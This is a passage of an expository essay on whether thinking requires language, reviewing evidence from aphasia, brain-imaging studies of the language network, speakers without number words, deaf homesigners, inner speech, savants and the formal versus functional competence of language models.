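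More recent studies have the same difficulty. Boston University's *Theory of Mind Deficits in People with Post-Stroke Aphasia* reports that 22 per cent of 44 people with aphasia were impaired on one nonverbal test of false belief and the rest were not. The researchers also scanned many of the participants for disease of the small blood vessels, because that could harm thinking too. The review *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* describes a study that compared 14 people who had a form of dementia that mainly affects language to 28 healthy people. The patients were worse at all four kinds of mental arithmetic. They were still worse with numbers overall after the researchers adjusted for their language scores, so the disease had probably damaged more than language.

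Baldo and colleagues say that language supports reasoning, not that reasoning is impossible without it, which is compatible with Varley's results. There is no clear case yet of someone who has lost nearly all understanding of both words and grammar but can still solve hard problems like card sorting. Such a person would be difficult to find and to test.

### The language network

Brain scans offer evidence from people with intact brains. *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes a set of closely connected areas, mostly at the front and side of the left half of the brain, called the language network. It responds when people hear, read or produce language, so it is distinct from the areas that control the mouth or analyse the sounds of speech. In an interview quoted by the McGovern Institute (2025), Fedorenko calls it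 "a glorified parser", meaning that it works out how the words of a sentence fit together.

The position of these areas varies from person to person, so researchers first locate them in each volunteer. The volunteer lies in a scanner that measures blood flow in the brain, which increases where brain cells are more active. The volunteer alternates between reading sentences and reading strings of made-up words such as "blunker" and "stowlaf". Both tasks involve looking at letters and sounding them out, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences are that person's language network.

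The same volunteer then does another task while the researchers measure activity in only those areas. If the task depends on language, those areas should respond much as they do to sentences, and otherwise about as weakly as they do to made-up words. In *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, volunteers decided which objects belonged to a category. The language network responded much more weakly to this task than to sentences, and its response was indistinguishable from its response to made-up words.

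Fedorenko and colleagues report the same pattern for arithmetic, formal logic, reading computer code, holding information in mind and thinking about what other people believe. They describe the language network as largely silent during all of these. The multiple demand network, a different group of brain areas, responds to many difficult tasks, including mathematics, logic, code and unfamiliar problems, and another network responds when people think about other minds. Damage to the multiple demand network lowers scores on tests of solving new problems, which is a reason to suspect that some of Baldo's patients reasoned poorly because their strokes had also damaged areas of this kind.

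The language network does respond during at least one nonverbal task. When volunteers look at pictures of events and judge what is happening, it responds, though less than it does to descriptions of the same events in words. Yet people with aphasia do as well as healthy people on a nonverbal test of this kind of understanding, so people may put the pictures into words out of habit, without needing to. Scans and studies of patients are therefore more convincing together, since a scan can show that people use an area for a task but not that they need it.

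Fedorenko and colleagues conclude from this evidence that no form of thought tested so far requires language, at least in adults. They allow that researchers may yet find a task that uses the language network and that people with aphasia cannot do. Their conclusion is also about which brain areas are active during a task. Someone might use language to learn multiplication, by chanting tables at school, and later multiply without using the language network.

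### Whether language is in one network

Some neuroscientists reject the idea of a language network altogether. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) do so in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, a letter replying to the review by Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev. They ask readers to imagine cutting the network out, keeping it alive in a vat and feeding it text. If it were the brain's language system, it should still understand the text, which they find implausible. They think the usual language areas are active because they connect many other areas, and that these other areas also do part of the language processing. This would explain why damage to them causes aphasia.

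They also call the method circular, because researchers define the network by its response to language and then report that it responds to language. They argue that the network appears only because researchers average over many different processes and large areas of the brain, and that particular aspects of language, when studied separately, turn up all over the brain. If so, low activity in the language network during arithmetic would not show that the brain was doing arithmetic without language.

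Fedorenko (2025) replied on social media. She agrees that many parts of the brain respond to language, but says the areas in the network differ because only language drives them. She adds that these areas are much smaller than the letter suggests, and that even the smallest units a scan can distinguish within them respond consistently to language.

The charge of circularity is only partly right. The method guarantees that the chosen areas will respond more to sentences than to made-up words, but not that they will be inactive during logic or arithmetic. Researchers can also find the network without using sentences. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* describes how a team first looked for areas whose activity rose and fell together, then checked what those areas did. The areas responded to meaningful sentences, while neighbouring networks hardly responded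 or became less active. More recently, Cory Shain and Fedorenko analysed scans of nearly 1,200 people and could pick out the network even when people were doing other tasks, such as matching coloured squares, as Nautilus' *We May Have Finally Identified the Brain’s Language Network* (2026) reports.

These results make it hard to dismiss the network as a product of averaging. They do not show that it does everything involved in understanding language, which Drijvers and colleagues also dispute. If they are right on this second point, the scans are weaker evidence that reasoning is separate from language. The evidence from aphasia would be less affected, because S.A. and the others failed tests of understanding sentences, wherever in the brain that understanding normally takes place.

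### Growing up without language

All the patients with aphasia had language when they were growing up, and so did the adults in the scanners. Language might be necessary for acquiring an ability but not for keeping it. Varley and colleagues raise this possibility. They think that number words may help children form ideas of number, and that grammar could serve as a model for other systems with a similar structure. But they point to children with language disorders whose mathematical ability doesn't match their language ability, which suggests that neither has to develop from the other.

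Fedorenko and colleagues reply that by about age four, children's language network is already separate from the brain areas for reasoning. This does not settle the question, because four-year-olds have been talking for years. Researchers still do not know what these brain areas do before a child learns any words, partly because toddlers rarely lie still in a scanner.

Deaf children whose hearing parents do not know a sign language provide a more direct test, because they may spend years with little or no language. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that this harms many aspects of thinking and that some kinds of reasoning develop late. They expect this because children learn much about the world from what others tell them. But they report that people who grew up this way can still learn mathematics, reason about relations between things and work out chains of causes. So a lack of early language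 does not make these abilities impossible, although many of these people learned some language later.

 

Baldo and colleagues describe a woman, "Chelsea", who did less well. She was born deaf, grew up in a rural area with few resources, and had no schooling or language until she received hearing aids at 32. Her family had no signs of their own to use with her, so she communicated by pointing, gesture and mime. She did household chores and looked after younger siblings. After 32, she learned many words but very little grammar.

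Chelsea scored in the average range or higher at jigsaw puzzles, at copying patterns with blocks and at finding what was missing from a picture. But she was consistently impaired at arranging pictures into stories. On a test in which people choose one of six pieces to complete a pattern, she solved every item that needed only a visual match and 20 per cent of those that needed reasoning about relations. Guessing would have given her about 17 per cent. Baldo and colleagues argue that a lack of schooling would have lowered all her scores, not just some. But school may give children more practice at abstract puzzles than at jigsaws. Her parents had left school early and did well on the tests, but they had both some schooling and a language.

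### Infants and animals

Infants have had little time to learn from language. Adams cites experiments in which 18-month-olds watched a person leave a room and someone else move an object while that person was away. The infants looked longer when the person came back and searched in the new place, as if they had expected the person to believe the object was still in the old one. Adams notes that the infants might only have learned how people usually behave, without thinking about beliefs. Other laboratories have had trouble repeating some results of this kind, and 18-month-olds already understand quite a few words.

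In 2018 Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues tested a simpler kind of reasoning, the process of elimination, in infants of 12 and 19 months. The infants saw two different objects with identical-looking tops go behind a screen. A cup then scooped up one of them, leaving only its top visible. When the other object came into view, an infant could work out which one was in the cup. The infants looked longer when the cup turned out to contain the wrong object. They seem to have reasoned that the cup held one object or the other, and not the one they could see, at an age when few children can say "or" or "not". But longer looking is an indirect sign, and the infants may have kept track of the possibilities without anything like those two concepts.

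Some animal experiments are easier to interpret than Betty's hook, because the task is unlike anything the animal does in the wild. Baldo and colleagues cite one on rats by Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues (2006). The rats learned that a light came before a tone and, separately, that the same light came before food. When they later heard the tone alone, they tended to look for food, as if they had inferred that the light had been on. Other rats could sound the tone by pressing a lever, and they looked for food less often after doing so. This makes sense if they had worked out that the lever, not the light, had caused the tone. Critics have suggested that pressing the lever got in the way of looking for food, but rats still looked when the lever produced a different sound that had itself come with food.

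If the rats did reason about causes, they needed no language to do so or to acquire the ability, but their inference was short. Baldo and colleagues also cite evidence that chimpanzees trained to use symbols solve problems better than those without that training. Nobody has shown that an animal or an infant can do anything like S.O.'s arithmetic, so the evidence that such demanding thought is possible without language still comes from people who once had it.

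## What language adds to human thinking

The patients who could subtract without following a sentence had all learned to subtract while they still had language. So language may contribute a great deal to human thinking even if people can often think without it. Researchers who defend such a contribution make at least four different claims, and each predicts something different:

- A developing mind needs language. If so, people who grow up without it should lack some abilities that adults keep after losing theirs.
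- Language makes some thinking easier. If so, people should do worse, but not fail completely, when something stops them from using words.
- Language supplies concepts that other people invented. If so, what people can do should depend on which words they have learned, and even a fluent speaker may lack a concept that the language has no word for.
- Language spreads results between people. If so, a group can know far more than any member could work out alone, even if each member reasons just as they would without language.

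Hardly anyone disputes that language helps people share the results of their thinking. Even Fedorenko and colleagues, who deny that thought requires language, call language a powerful tool for passing on cultural knowledge. The other claims are more controversial, and researchers have tested them by studying how people handle exact numbers, understand other people's false beliefs and find their way after becoming disoriented.

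### Exact numbers

Infants and many animals can tell apart sets of one, two and three things and can estimate larger amounts, but telling eight from nine is harder. The Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people in the Brazilian Amazon, have no exact number words, which makes them an important test case.

Gordon (2004), in *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, laid out objects in front of seven Pirahã adults and asked them to put down the same number of batteries. They were fairly accurate up to two or three. When they only had to match one row of batteries with another, they got about 75 per cent right even for the largest rows, but in some harder versions they got none of the largest sets right. Their mistakes were not random. Their answers were right on average, and the spread of the answers grew in proportion to the number:

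$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of the answers}}{\text{number of objects}}\approx 0.15$$

For ten objects, the Pirahã's answers were typically off by one or two. College students do about as well when they estimate without counting. Gordon concluded that the Pirahã could not represent exact quantities of even four or five, and called this a rare case of language determining what people can think.

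Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, first checked what the Pirahã words mean. When the researchers added spools of thread one at a time, speakers used the word *hói* only for a single spool. When the researchers started with ten spools and took them away, speakers used *hói* for as many as six, so it probably means something like "few". Fourteen adults then tried to match the number of spools with the same number of balloons. They succeeded in 54 of 56 trials when they could line up the balloons with the spools, but in only 24 of 56 when the researchers hid the spools, and again in 24 of 56 when the row of spools pointed away from them.

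These adults evidently understood that the two sets had to match exactly, but they had trouble keeping track of an exact number from one time or place to another. Frank and colleagues therefore describe number words as a "cognitive technology", a tool that helps people remember and compare quantities but does not create the idea of exact quantity.

A third team tested fourteen other Pirahã speakers. Caleb Everett (2013) reports in *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* that they scored exactly the same on the two harder tasks, but only 32 of 56 on the easy one. He suspects that the people in the 2008 study did better because a linguist had lived in their village and tried to teach them newly invented number words. The 2008 team's laboratory replies in MIT's *The relationship between culture and cognition / language* that none of these villagers knew any number words, and that they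 failed every task in which counting would have helped. It adds that people who fail the easy task may think a rough match is enough. This is a fair point, because someone who succeeds must have understood the task, whereas someone who fails may not have. At least some people without number words can apparently recognise an exact match, but this is not certain given the disagreement about the villagers' lessons.

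The Pirahã also differ from city-dwellers in how often they need exact numbers. To separate language from culture, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had learned neither a spoken language nor a sign language. They communicated by homesign, a system of gestures that a deaf person develops at home, usually with hearing relatives. All four had jobs and used money. On set-matching tasks, they got 93 per cent right for sets of up to three and 33 per cent for larger ones. For the larger sets, hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school got 91 per cent right, and deaf users of American Sign Language got 94 per cent.

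The homesigners did know that numbers are exact. In another task, the experimenter put objects in a box, held up that number of fingers, and then stirred the objects or changed how many there were. When the number stayed the same, the homesigners nearly always repeated the experimenter's gesture. When it changed, they never did, and they usually adjusted their fingers in the right direction. But they often held up slightly too many or too few. One who was retelling a story about ten sheep held up nine fingers.

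The link between number words and exact numbers also appears among people who share a language. The Tsimane' of Bolivia have words for large numbers, but some adults can count much further than others. In *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) gave 30 Tsimane' adults a matching task and estimated the point at which each person began to approximate. Nobody stayed exact beyond the highest number they could count to. Awetý, another Amazonian language, has twenty number words. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) found that twelve Awetý speakers matched rows of up to twenty blocks with about 97 per cent accuracy. The researchers did not test larger numbers, and many of the speakers also knew number words in other languages.

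Number words may not be the only tool for handling exact quantities. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, a study of how children in an Amazonian group learn to count, describes an experiment with Australian children whose languages, Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, lack words for high numbers. They did as well as English-speaking children in Melbourne, who relied on language, by using the spatial arrangement of the objects. Digits can also work, as S.O. showed when he wrote the right digits for quantities he could not name. So people seem to need some learned method for keeping track of large exact numbers, and a list of number words is the usual one. This is good evidence that language supplies useful concepts, but a child who learned to count on an abacus might do just as well.

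### Other people's false beliefs

People with severe aphasia can often still work out what someone else wrongly believes. To find out whether people need language to acquire this ability, researchers again went to Nicaragua. Deaf children who met at a school in the capital around 1980 had no sign language to learn, so they began to create one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. Younger children who arrived later learned it from them and made it richer. The older group therefore grew up with a simpler form of the language than the younger group did.

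Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested both groups as adolescents and adults in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009). The test used pictures and few words, and the right answer depended on a character's mistaken belief. The older group used fewer verbs such as "think" and "know", and did worse on the test, despite having watched and dealt with other people for longer. Over the next two years, some of them learned more of these verbs and also improved on the test. Better language might have helped them directly. They might also have had more conversations about what people think, and learned from those.

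Other researchers have pointed to grammar. In the sentence "Ana thinks that there are matches in the box", the words after "that" can be false while the whole sentence is true. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, some researchers report that training young children on such sentences helps them pass tests of false belief. Fedorenko and colleagues doubt that this shows a need for language, partly because the brain areas for language and for reasoning are already distinct in young children.

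Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four homesigners with a method that needed almost no instructions. Each participant first fell for two tricks: a plate of four ceramic cookies next to a plate of two real ones, and a matchbox that contained a key. A newcomer then faced the same choices, and the participant earned a little money for correctly predicting what the newcomer would do. To pass, the participant had to predict that the newcomer would choose the fake cookies and would try to use the matchbox to light something.

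| Group | Passed with the cookies | Passed with the matchbox |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Older group of Nicaraguan signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners always predicted that the newcomer would act on what the homesigners knew to be true, so they were not guessing. They could also say what another person saw from a different position, and what an old photograph showed after the scene had changed. So they could think about outdated information and other points of view, but did not apply this ability to beliefs.

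The samples are very small. Only half of the Spanish speakers passed the cookie test, and if the homesigners had been equally likely to pass, all four would still have failed about one time in sixteen. The Spanish speakers who failed had heard a full language from birth, so language is clearly not enough to pass this test. Schooling or practice with experiments may also help. Even so, the two Nicaraguan studies are among the better evidence that language matters while an ability develops. They don't show that the ability is impossible without language, and some of Pyers and Senghas's participants acquired it as adults.

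### Combining different kinds of information

In *The cognitive functions of language* (2002), the philosopher Peter Carruthers proposes that language combines information from many specialised systems in the mind. He thinks each system deals with one kind of information, such as the shape of a space or the colour of a surface. A sentence such as "the toy is left of the blue wall" can combine a direction with a colour. On his view, people do this kind of combined thinking in sentences, which they need not say aloud or even be aware of.

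The main evidence came from experiments in a small rectangular room. A child watches someone hide a toy in one corner. An adult then covers the child's eyes and turns the child around until the child is disoriented. The room's shape narrows the search to two corners, because diagonally opposite corners look the same. Both might have a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right. If one wall is blue, anyone who combines its colour with the room's shape can pick the right corner. In 1994 Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke reported that adults used the blue wall, but toddlers ignored it and searched the two corners about equally, as rats had done in a similar experiment.

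Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) then had adults do the task while repeating recorded speech as they heard it, a technique called verbal shadowing. These adults searched like toddlers, while others who clapped along to a rhythm still used the blue wall. Carruthers's proposal predicts these results if shadowing occupies the language that people would otherwise use to combine colour and shape.

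Later experiments weakened this evidence considerably. Amy Learmonth and colleagues found in 2001 that toddlers did use a landmark in a room with four times the floor area. In 2002, Valeria Sovrano and colleagues showed that fish could combine a blue wall with the shape of a tank. Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe repeated the shadowing experiment in 2008 and found that adults who knew the task in advance could use the coloured wall while shadowing. A spatial task interfered at least as much as the verbal one. In a larger room, neither task stopped people from using the wall.

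Carruthers could reply that fish combine colour and shape in some other way, but he would then have to explain why people could not do the same. The evidence better supports a smaller role for language during development. *Spatial and numerical abilities without a complete natural language* describes a deaf 13-year-old with very limited language who did well when either shape or a landmark was enough to find something, but badly when the task required both. The child was good with exact numbers and number words but poor with words for space. In Nicaragua, the younger signers described locations more consistently than the older ones and were better at finding hidden objects after being turned around. Words such as "left" may help people notice and remember a combination that they could have made without those words.

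### Talking to oneself

Carruthers thinks much of this combining goes unnoticed, but people also talk to themselves in ways they can hear. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave an influential account of how this self-talk begins in *Thought and Language* (1934). He believed that thinking and speech start separately in infancy and come together at about age two. Children first use speech with other people. Later, they talk aloud to themselves while they play or work, and around school age this talk becomes silent.

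Jean Piaget thought that children talk to themselves because they have not yet learned to take account of a listener, and that they grow out of it. Vygotsky thought that talking to themselves helps children plan. To test this, he made tasks harder, for instance by leaving out a pencil that a child needed, and found that children talked to themselves almost twice as much. One boy was drawing a tram when his pencil broke. He muttered "It's broken", put the pencil aside and painted a tram that had been in an accident.

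Vygotsky's example shows a child using words to change his plan, but it can't show that he needed them. A better test is whether people who talk to themselves less think worse. In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (2024), Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech were worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of two pictured things rhymed. They were no worse at switching between tasks, which psychologists had thought depended on silent reminders.

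So a lack of inner speech seems to make it harder to work with words themselves, but makes less difference to at least one kind of self-control. However, people may report their inner speech inaccurately, and some may talk aloud when a task is hard or use words without noticing. The results fit better with the idea that inner speech is a useful habit for some tasks than with the idea that all complex thought consists of it.

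Words can also affect thinking in subtler ways. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites evidence that Russian speakers tell these two blues apart faster, but lose this advantage while doing another task that involves words. English speakers can see the same difference, so having separate words speeds up the judgement but isn't necessary for it.

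### Whether separate brain areas show independence

Brain scans show little activity in the language network while people do arithmetic or think about other minds. Lupyan and colleagues accept this, but deny it shows that such thinking is independent of language. They suggest that people process sounds and grammar in specialised areas because they practise these skills so much. Language could become separate like this even if it had helped to shape the rest of the mind.

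There is evidence that language can influence mental processes that are separate from it. Vision is not a linguistic process, but hearing a word can help people see a picture they would otherwise miss. People also learn a new category more easily when it has a name, even with the same experience of its members. Fedorenko and colleagues mention a similar effect in children, who do better on some problems about relative size when an experimenter calls the bigger object "daddy" and the smaller one "baby".

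Lupyan and colleagues also compare the brain with a language model, in which researchers have found specialised circuits for grammatical tasks. The model probably uses different circuits to make a verb agree with its noun and to diagnose a patient. Even so, its skill at diagnosis clearly has something to do with language, since it learned both skills mainly from text.

Their point about cause is right, so a quiet language network is not enough to conclude that language had no part in forming an ability. But this shows only that language could have had an influence. To show that it did, researchers have to change people's language and see whether their thinking changes. The experiments with names do this, because the researchers decide who gets a name. Lupyan and colleagues also rely on people with aphasia and on deaf children who had no early access to a sign language. These cases are harder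 to interpret, since brain injury or a lack of schooling could affect thinking directly.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Lupyan and colleagues do not say that people think in language, and Fedorenko and colleagues accept that growing up without language is harmful. They disagree mainly about how much learning words in childhood contributes to adult reasoning. Lupyan and colleagues suggest comparing AI systems trained on language with systems trained only on other data. They expect the systems without language to match the intelligence of animals but to struggle with analogies and with sophisticated reasoning about other minds. The comparison would show what machines can learn from language, a question the philosopher Daniel Rothschild has also examined, but people may learn from language differently.

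### What language is for

Fedorenko and colleagues argue that languages are easy to speak, understand and learn, as they should be if language is mainly a means of communication. Common words tend to be short, and a language's sounds tend to be distinct enough to tell apart in noise. Words for relatives and colours strike a good balance between being few enough to learn and precise enough to be useful.

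Word order provides an example that can be measured. In "Lana ate five apples", the word "five" depends on "apples" but has no direct link to "Lana". Linguists call each direct link a dependency. Its length is the difference between the positions of the two words, so neighbouring words are at a distance of one. The total for a sentence is

$$D=\sum_{(i,j)}|i-j|$$

where each pair $(i,j)$ gives the positions of two linked words. In "gave pizza to monkeys", the links are gave–pizza (1), gave–to (2) and to–monkeys (1), so $D=4$. If English put "to" after its noun, as in "gave pizza monkeys to", the link between "gave" and "to" would have a length of 3 and the total would be 5.

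The difference grows in longer sentences. Fedorenko and colleagues use "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", which has seven links of length 1 and three of length 2, for a total of 13. A Japanese-like order, which puts verbs after their objects and words like "to" after their nouns, gives 15. Two orders that mix the English and Japanese patterns give 20 and 22, and such mixtures are rare among languages. Across 37 languages, real sentences had shorter links than versions in which researchers kept the same words linked but put them in random order. Long links make sentences harder to produce and understand, so this is what we would expect if languages had changed to suit their speakers and listeners.

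The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that language is primarily for thought. One of his reasons is that ambiguous words such as "bank" can confuse a listener, which seems a strange flaw in a system for communication. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that context usually makes the meaning clear, so speakers can reuse short words and leave out what the listener already knows. They mention an artificial language whose inventor tried to remove all ambiguity and made it too complicated for anyone to learn. They add that our thoughts do not seem ambiguous, so ambiguity is no easier to explain if language is for thinking.

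Chomsky's supporters have a more general answer. In his view, the core of language is an internal system that builds phrases inside other phrases, and speech and signing only express what it builds. In his example "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim", people understand that the eagles swim instinctively, even though "fly" is closer to "instinctively" than "swim" is. The sentence's structure, rather than the distance between words, determines which verb "instinctively" modifies. On this view, short dependencies may show that speech and signing are efficient, but they are weak evidence of what the internal system is for.

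Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, goes further and compares language to art, which can communicate without existing for that purpose. He thinks language creates thoughts, mainly so that people can communicate with themselves. But the evidence from aphasia and brain scans counts against this idea if "language" means the system people use to understand and produce sentences. A Chomskyan could reply that it means a separate internal system, which survives when a person can no longer use sentences. That would make the claim much harder to test and bring it close to Fodor's view that people think in an inner code.

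The evidence about efficiency also has limits. Short dependencies would also help someone talking silently to themselves, by giving them less to keep in mind. Even if languages now suit communication well, this does not show how language began, since a trait can evolve for one purpose and later serve another. Fedorenko and colleagues avoid strong claims about its origins for this reason. It is also unclear what would make one use of language primary. For example, a Tsimane' adult can use the same number words to tell a neighbour how many fish there are and to keep count of them when alone.

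## Fluency and reasoning as separate abilities

Number words may help people reason, but people who know them can still reason badly. The sufficiency claim, that full command of language guarantees complex thought, therefore needs separate evidence. Psychologists have found people who talk much better than they solve problems, but they have not found anyone who speaks perfectly and cannot reason at all.

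### People who talk better than they reason

Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition caused by the loss of about 25 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome have an average IQ of about 60, against 100 in the general population, and most need help with daily life as adults. Many are talkative and fond of unusual words. Ursula Bellugi, an American researcher who began to study the syndrome in the 1980s, described an 18-year-old with an IQ of 49 who tried to draw an elephant. The drawing was a set of scattered parts that nobody could have recognised without the labels. But the teenager could describe an elephant in fluent sentences, and mentioned "ears that can blow in the wind".

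Cases like this made Williams syndrome a textbook example of good language without good reasoning, but later studies weakened the example. In 1997 Annette Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues reported that English speakers with the syndrome often misunderstood complicated sentences, such as those with one clause inside another. French speakers with the syndrome were worse than five-year-olds at keeping the grammatical gender of invented nouns consistent. Children with the syndrome also start to talk late. Carolyn Mervis and colleagues tested larger groups and found that verbal scores roughly matched nonverbal reasoning scores. The children did far worse at spatial tasks, such as copying a pattern with blocks. The elephant may therefore show a problem with drawing more than with thinking.

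A British man known as Christopher is a clearer case. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied him for years and wrote *The Mind of a Savant* (1995) about him. Christopher has had brain damage since infancy and lives in sheltered housing because he cannot look after himself, yet he can read, write or translate more than fifteen languages. He scored about 40 to 76 on nonverbal IQ tests and about 90 to 100 on verbal ones. On a vocabulary test with an average of 100, he scored 121 in English and 114 in German. But he could not learn to play noughts and crosses, and he believed the number of beads in a row changed when someone spread them out.

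Christopher's language is not fully typical either. Smith and Tsimpli found that he relies heavily on English grammar when he uses other languages. He tends to translate word by word and often does not notice when the result makes no sense. His verbal IQ is also hard to interpret, because verbal IQ tests include questions about general knowledge and about what two things have in common, and scoring near the average on these takes some thinking.

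Semantic dementia is a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of the world. Mahowald and colleagues note that people with the disease can still speak but may not know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when researchers test them with pictures. As the disease progresses, they also lose the meanings of many words, so their command of language declines too.

Taken with the men who could subtract but not follow a sentence, these cases suggest a double dissociation, in which either ability can be much better than the other. The evidence that language can be much better than reasoning is less clear-cut. Christopher's case shows that a person can be excellent with languages without reasoning equally well, since he is poor at simple puzzles. But he and people with Williams syndrome do reason to some extent, and nobody has used such cases to refute the weaker idea that anyone with full command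 of a language can do at least some complex thinking.

### How the brain handles well-formed nonsense

Brain scans offer another way to separate language from thought. Researchers can measure how the language network responds to sentences that are grammatical but absurd, such as Chomsky's well-known "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". In the Quanta Magazine interview *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language*, Fedorenko says the network responds just as strongly to such sentences as to plausible ones. She calls it "a pretty shallow system" that handles at most eight to ten words at a time, and compares it with early language models, which learned how words relate to each other.

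The network is partly sensitive to meaning. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that sentences made of invented words raise brain activity less than real sentences do. Mahowald and colleagues add that the network responds to the meanings of words and to how they combine. However, its response does not seem to depend on whether the combined meaning could be true.

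*What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) uses this finding in a theory of understanding. They propose that the language network recognises the words in a sentence, works out how they fit together and forms a rough representation of the meaning. This representation is not tied to particular words, since it is similar for paraphrases and translations of the sentence. But it draws only on how people use language, and has no link to what the listener knows about the world. To understand the sentence deeply, the listener's brain must pass the representation on to other areas, which can build a model of the situation. They call this transfer exportation.

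One of their examples is "The man transfers the wet glue from one piece of wood to another." A listener may picture the man scraping the glue off with a knife, or pressing the two pieces together. The sentence doesn't say how he does it, so the listener has to infer the method from knowledge of glue and wood. Another example is "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until one tries to work out what it means. Many people miss the problem at first, perhaps because they process the sentence only shallowly.

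The evidence for exportation is strongest for thoughts about other people's minds. One area on the right side of the brain responds when people read about what a character believes, but not in the same way when they read a passage that requires a similar inference about a physical representation. It responds to beliefs even when the reader has no question to answer. It also responds to silent films about what people are thinking, so it is not specific to language.

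The evidence for other kinds of content is weaker. Brain areas that help people predict how objects will behave respond more to verbal problems about the physical world than to those about people, and early evidence suggests that descriptions of places engage areas for navigation. Researchers do not yet know whether the area that recognises faces becomes active when someone reads a description of a face. Casto and colleagues acknowledge that some studies have found no exportation, and that activity in these areas does not prove understanding, since a reader may try to picture a scene and fail. There is no agreed measure of how deeply a person has understood something, which makes the theory hard to refute.

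The theory offers an explanation for the signs of language processing that Drijvers and colleagues find all over the brain. If the language network passes its results to other areas, many of them should become active when people listen to a story, even though they also do other work. Unlike Drijvers and colleagues, Casto and colleagues hold that every sentence goes through the language network first and that some go no further.

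If this is right, every speaker has a brain system that handles grammar and word meanings very well and cannot reason. That counts against the sufficiency claim, provided "command of language" means only those skills. But a healthy person never converses using the language network alone. It is connected to the rest of the brain, and when the person says something sensible, other areas have usually supplied the thought. Casto and colleagues suggest that shallow understanding might be enough for small talk with a receptionist. Finding out how much more it can do requires a system that has language and little else, and they think early language models come closest.

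### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues based their distinction between formal and functional competence on this evidence about the brain. One could test formal competence by asking a speaker to choose between "is" and "are" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep". The verb has to match "dogs", although "bedroom" is closer to it. One could test functional competence with "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Both sentences are grammatical, but anyone keeping track of the situation will notice that there is no dog to be brown. Language models of the time sometimes made this kind of mistake.

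A single expression can test both fluency and reasoning. Models could recognise the correct form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but had more trouble inferring from it that if the syntax has improved, so have the semantics.

Mahowald and colleagues use the distinction to explain two common mistakes, which they call fallacies:

- "Good at language, so good at thought": an observer sees long, coherent text and concludes that its author must have knowledge and reasoning ability.
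- "Bad at thought, so bad at language": an observer sees a model fail at common sense and concludes that it cannot be a good model of language.

The two claims imply each other, so Christopher is a counterexample to both. He has an excellent vocabulary in several languages but fails at noughts and crosses.

In a 2024 review, Mahowald and colleagues found that language models fitted the distinction well. They compared how models of different periods completed the phrase "The meaning of life is". One from 2011 produced "less favorable to the good boy for when to remove her bigger". OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, wrote grammatical sentences that made little sense, and GPT-4's answer could have come from a person. The models had become grammatical before they made sense. Models can also learn grammar from limited text. On one test, a model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears picked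 the grammatical sentence out of a pair 86 per cent of the time, against 89 per cent for people.

Mahowald and colleagues' findings on functional competence were much more mixed. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones, and GPT-4 still struggled with large numbers. Models stated falsehoods and gave different answers when someone reworded a question. They interpreted metaphors better than sarcasm. Some researchers announced that models could work out what a character in a story falsely believes, but when others made small changes to the stories, such as having someone tell the character the truth, the models did worse than chance. Mahowald and colleagues concluded that models learn grammar from predicting the next word, but this training does not reliably teach them to reason.

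Those results are now out of date. Developers have trained newer models extensively on reasoning, and these models solve mathematical problems far harder than three-digit sums. Mahowald also describes the newer models differently. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) write that it is hard to maintain that the leading models do not understand language at all, and that they have plainly mastered its normal use.

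Futrell and Mahowald give an example that requires more than fluent grammar. Critics had asked models to pretend that "glart" can mean both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing, and then to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were not sure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics wanted and added that it could change if the new verb worked like "like" instead of "please". Futrell and Mahowald warn against judging models by single questions, but this one illustrates well how much the models have improved.

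So fluent models are no longer necessarily poor reasoners, but this does not settle whether the sufficiency claim is true. GPT-2 remains a counterexample to the idea that good grammar brings good reasoning. High scores on both kinds of task also do not show that the tasks depend on the same ability, since a person can be good at both tennis and chess.

### Looking for the division inside models

Mahowald and colleagues suggested that a model would need separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence, or would at least benefit from them. Developers could build in the separation, or it could develop during training. Researchers can look for it more directly in a model than in a brain, because they can switch off any part of the model and see what goes wrong.

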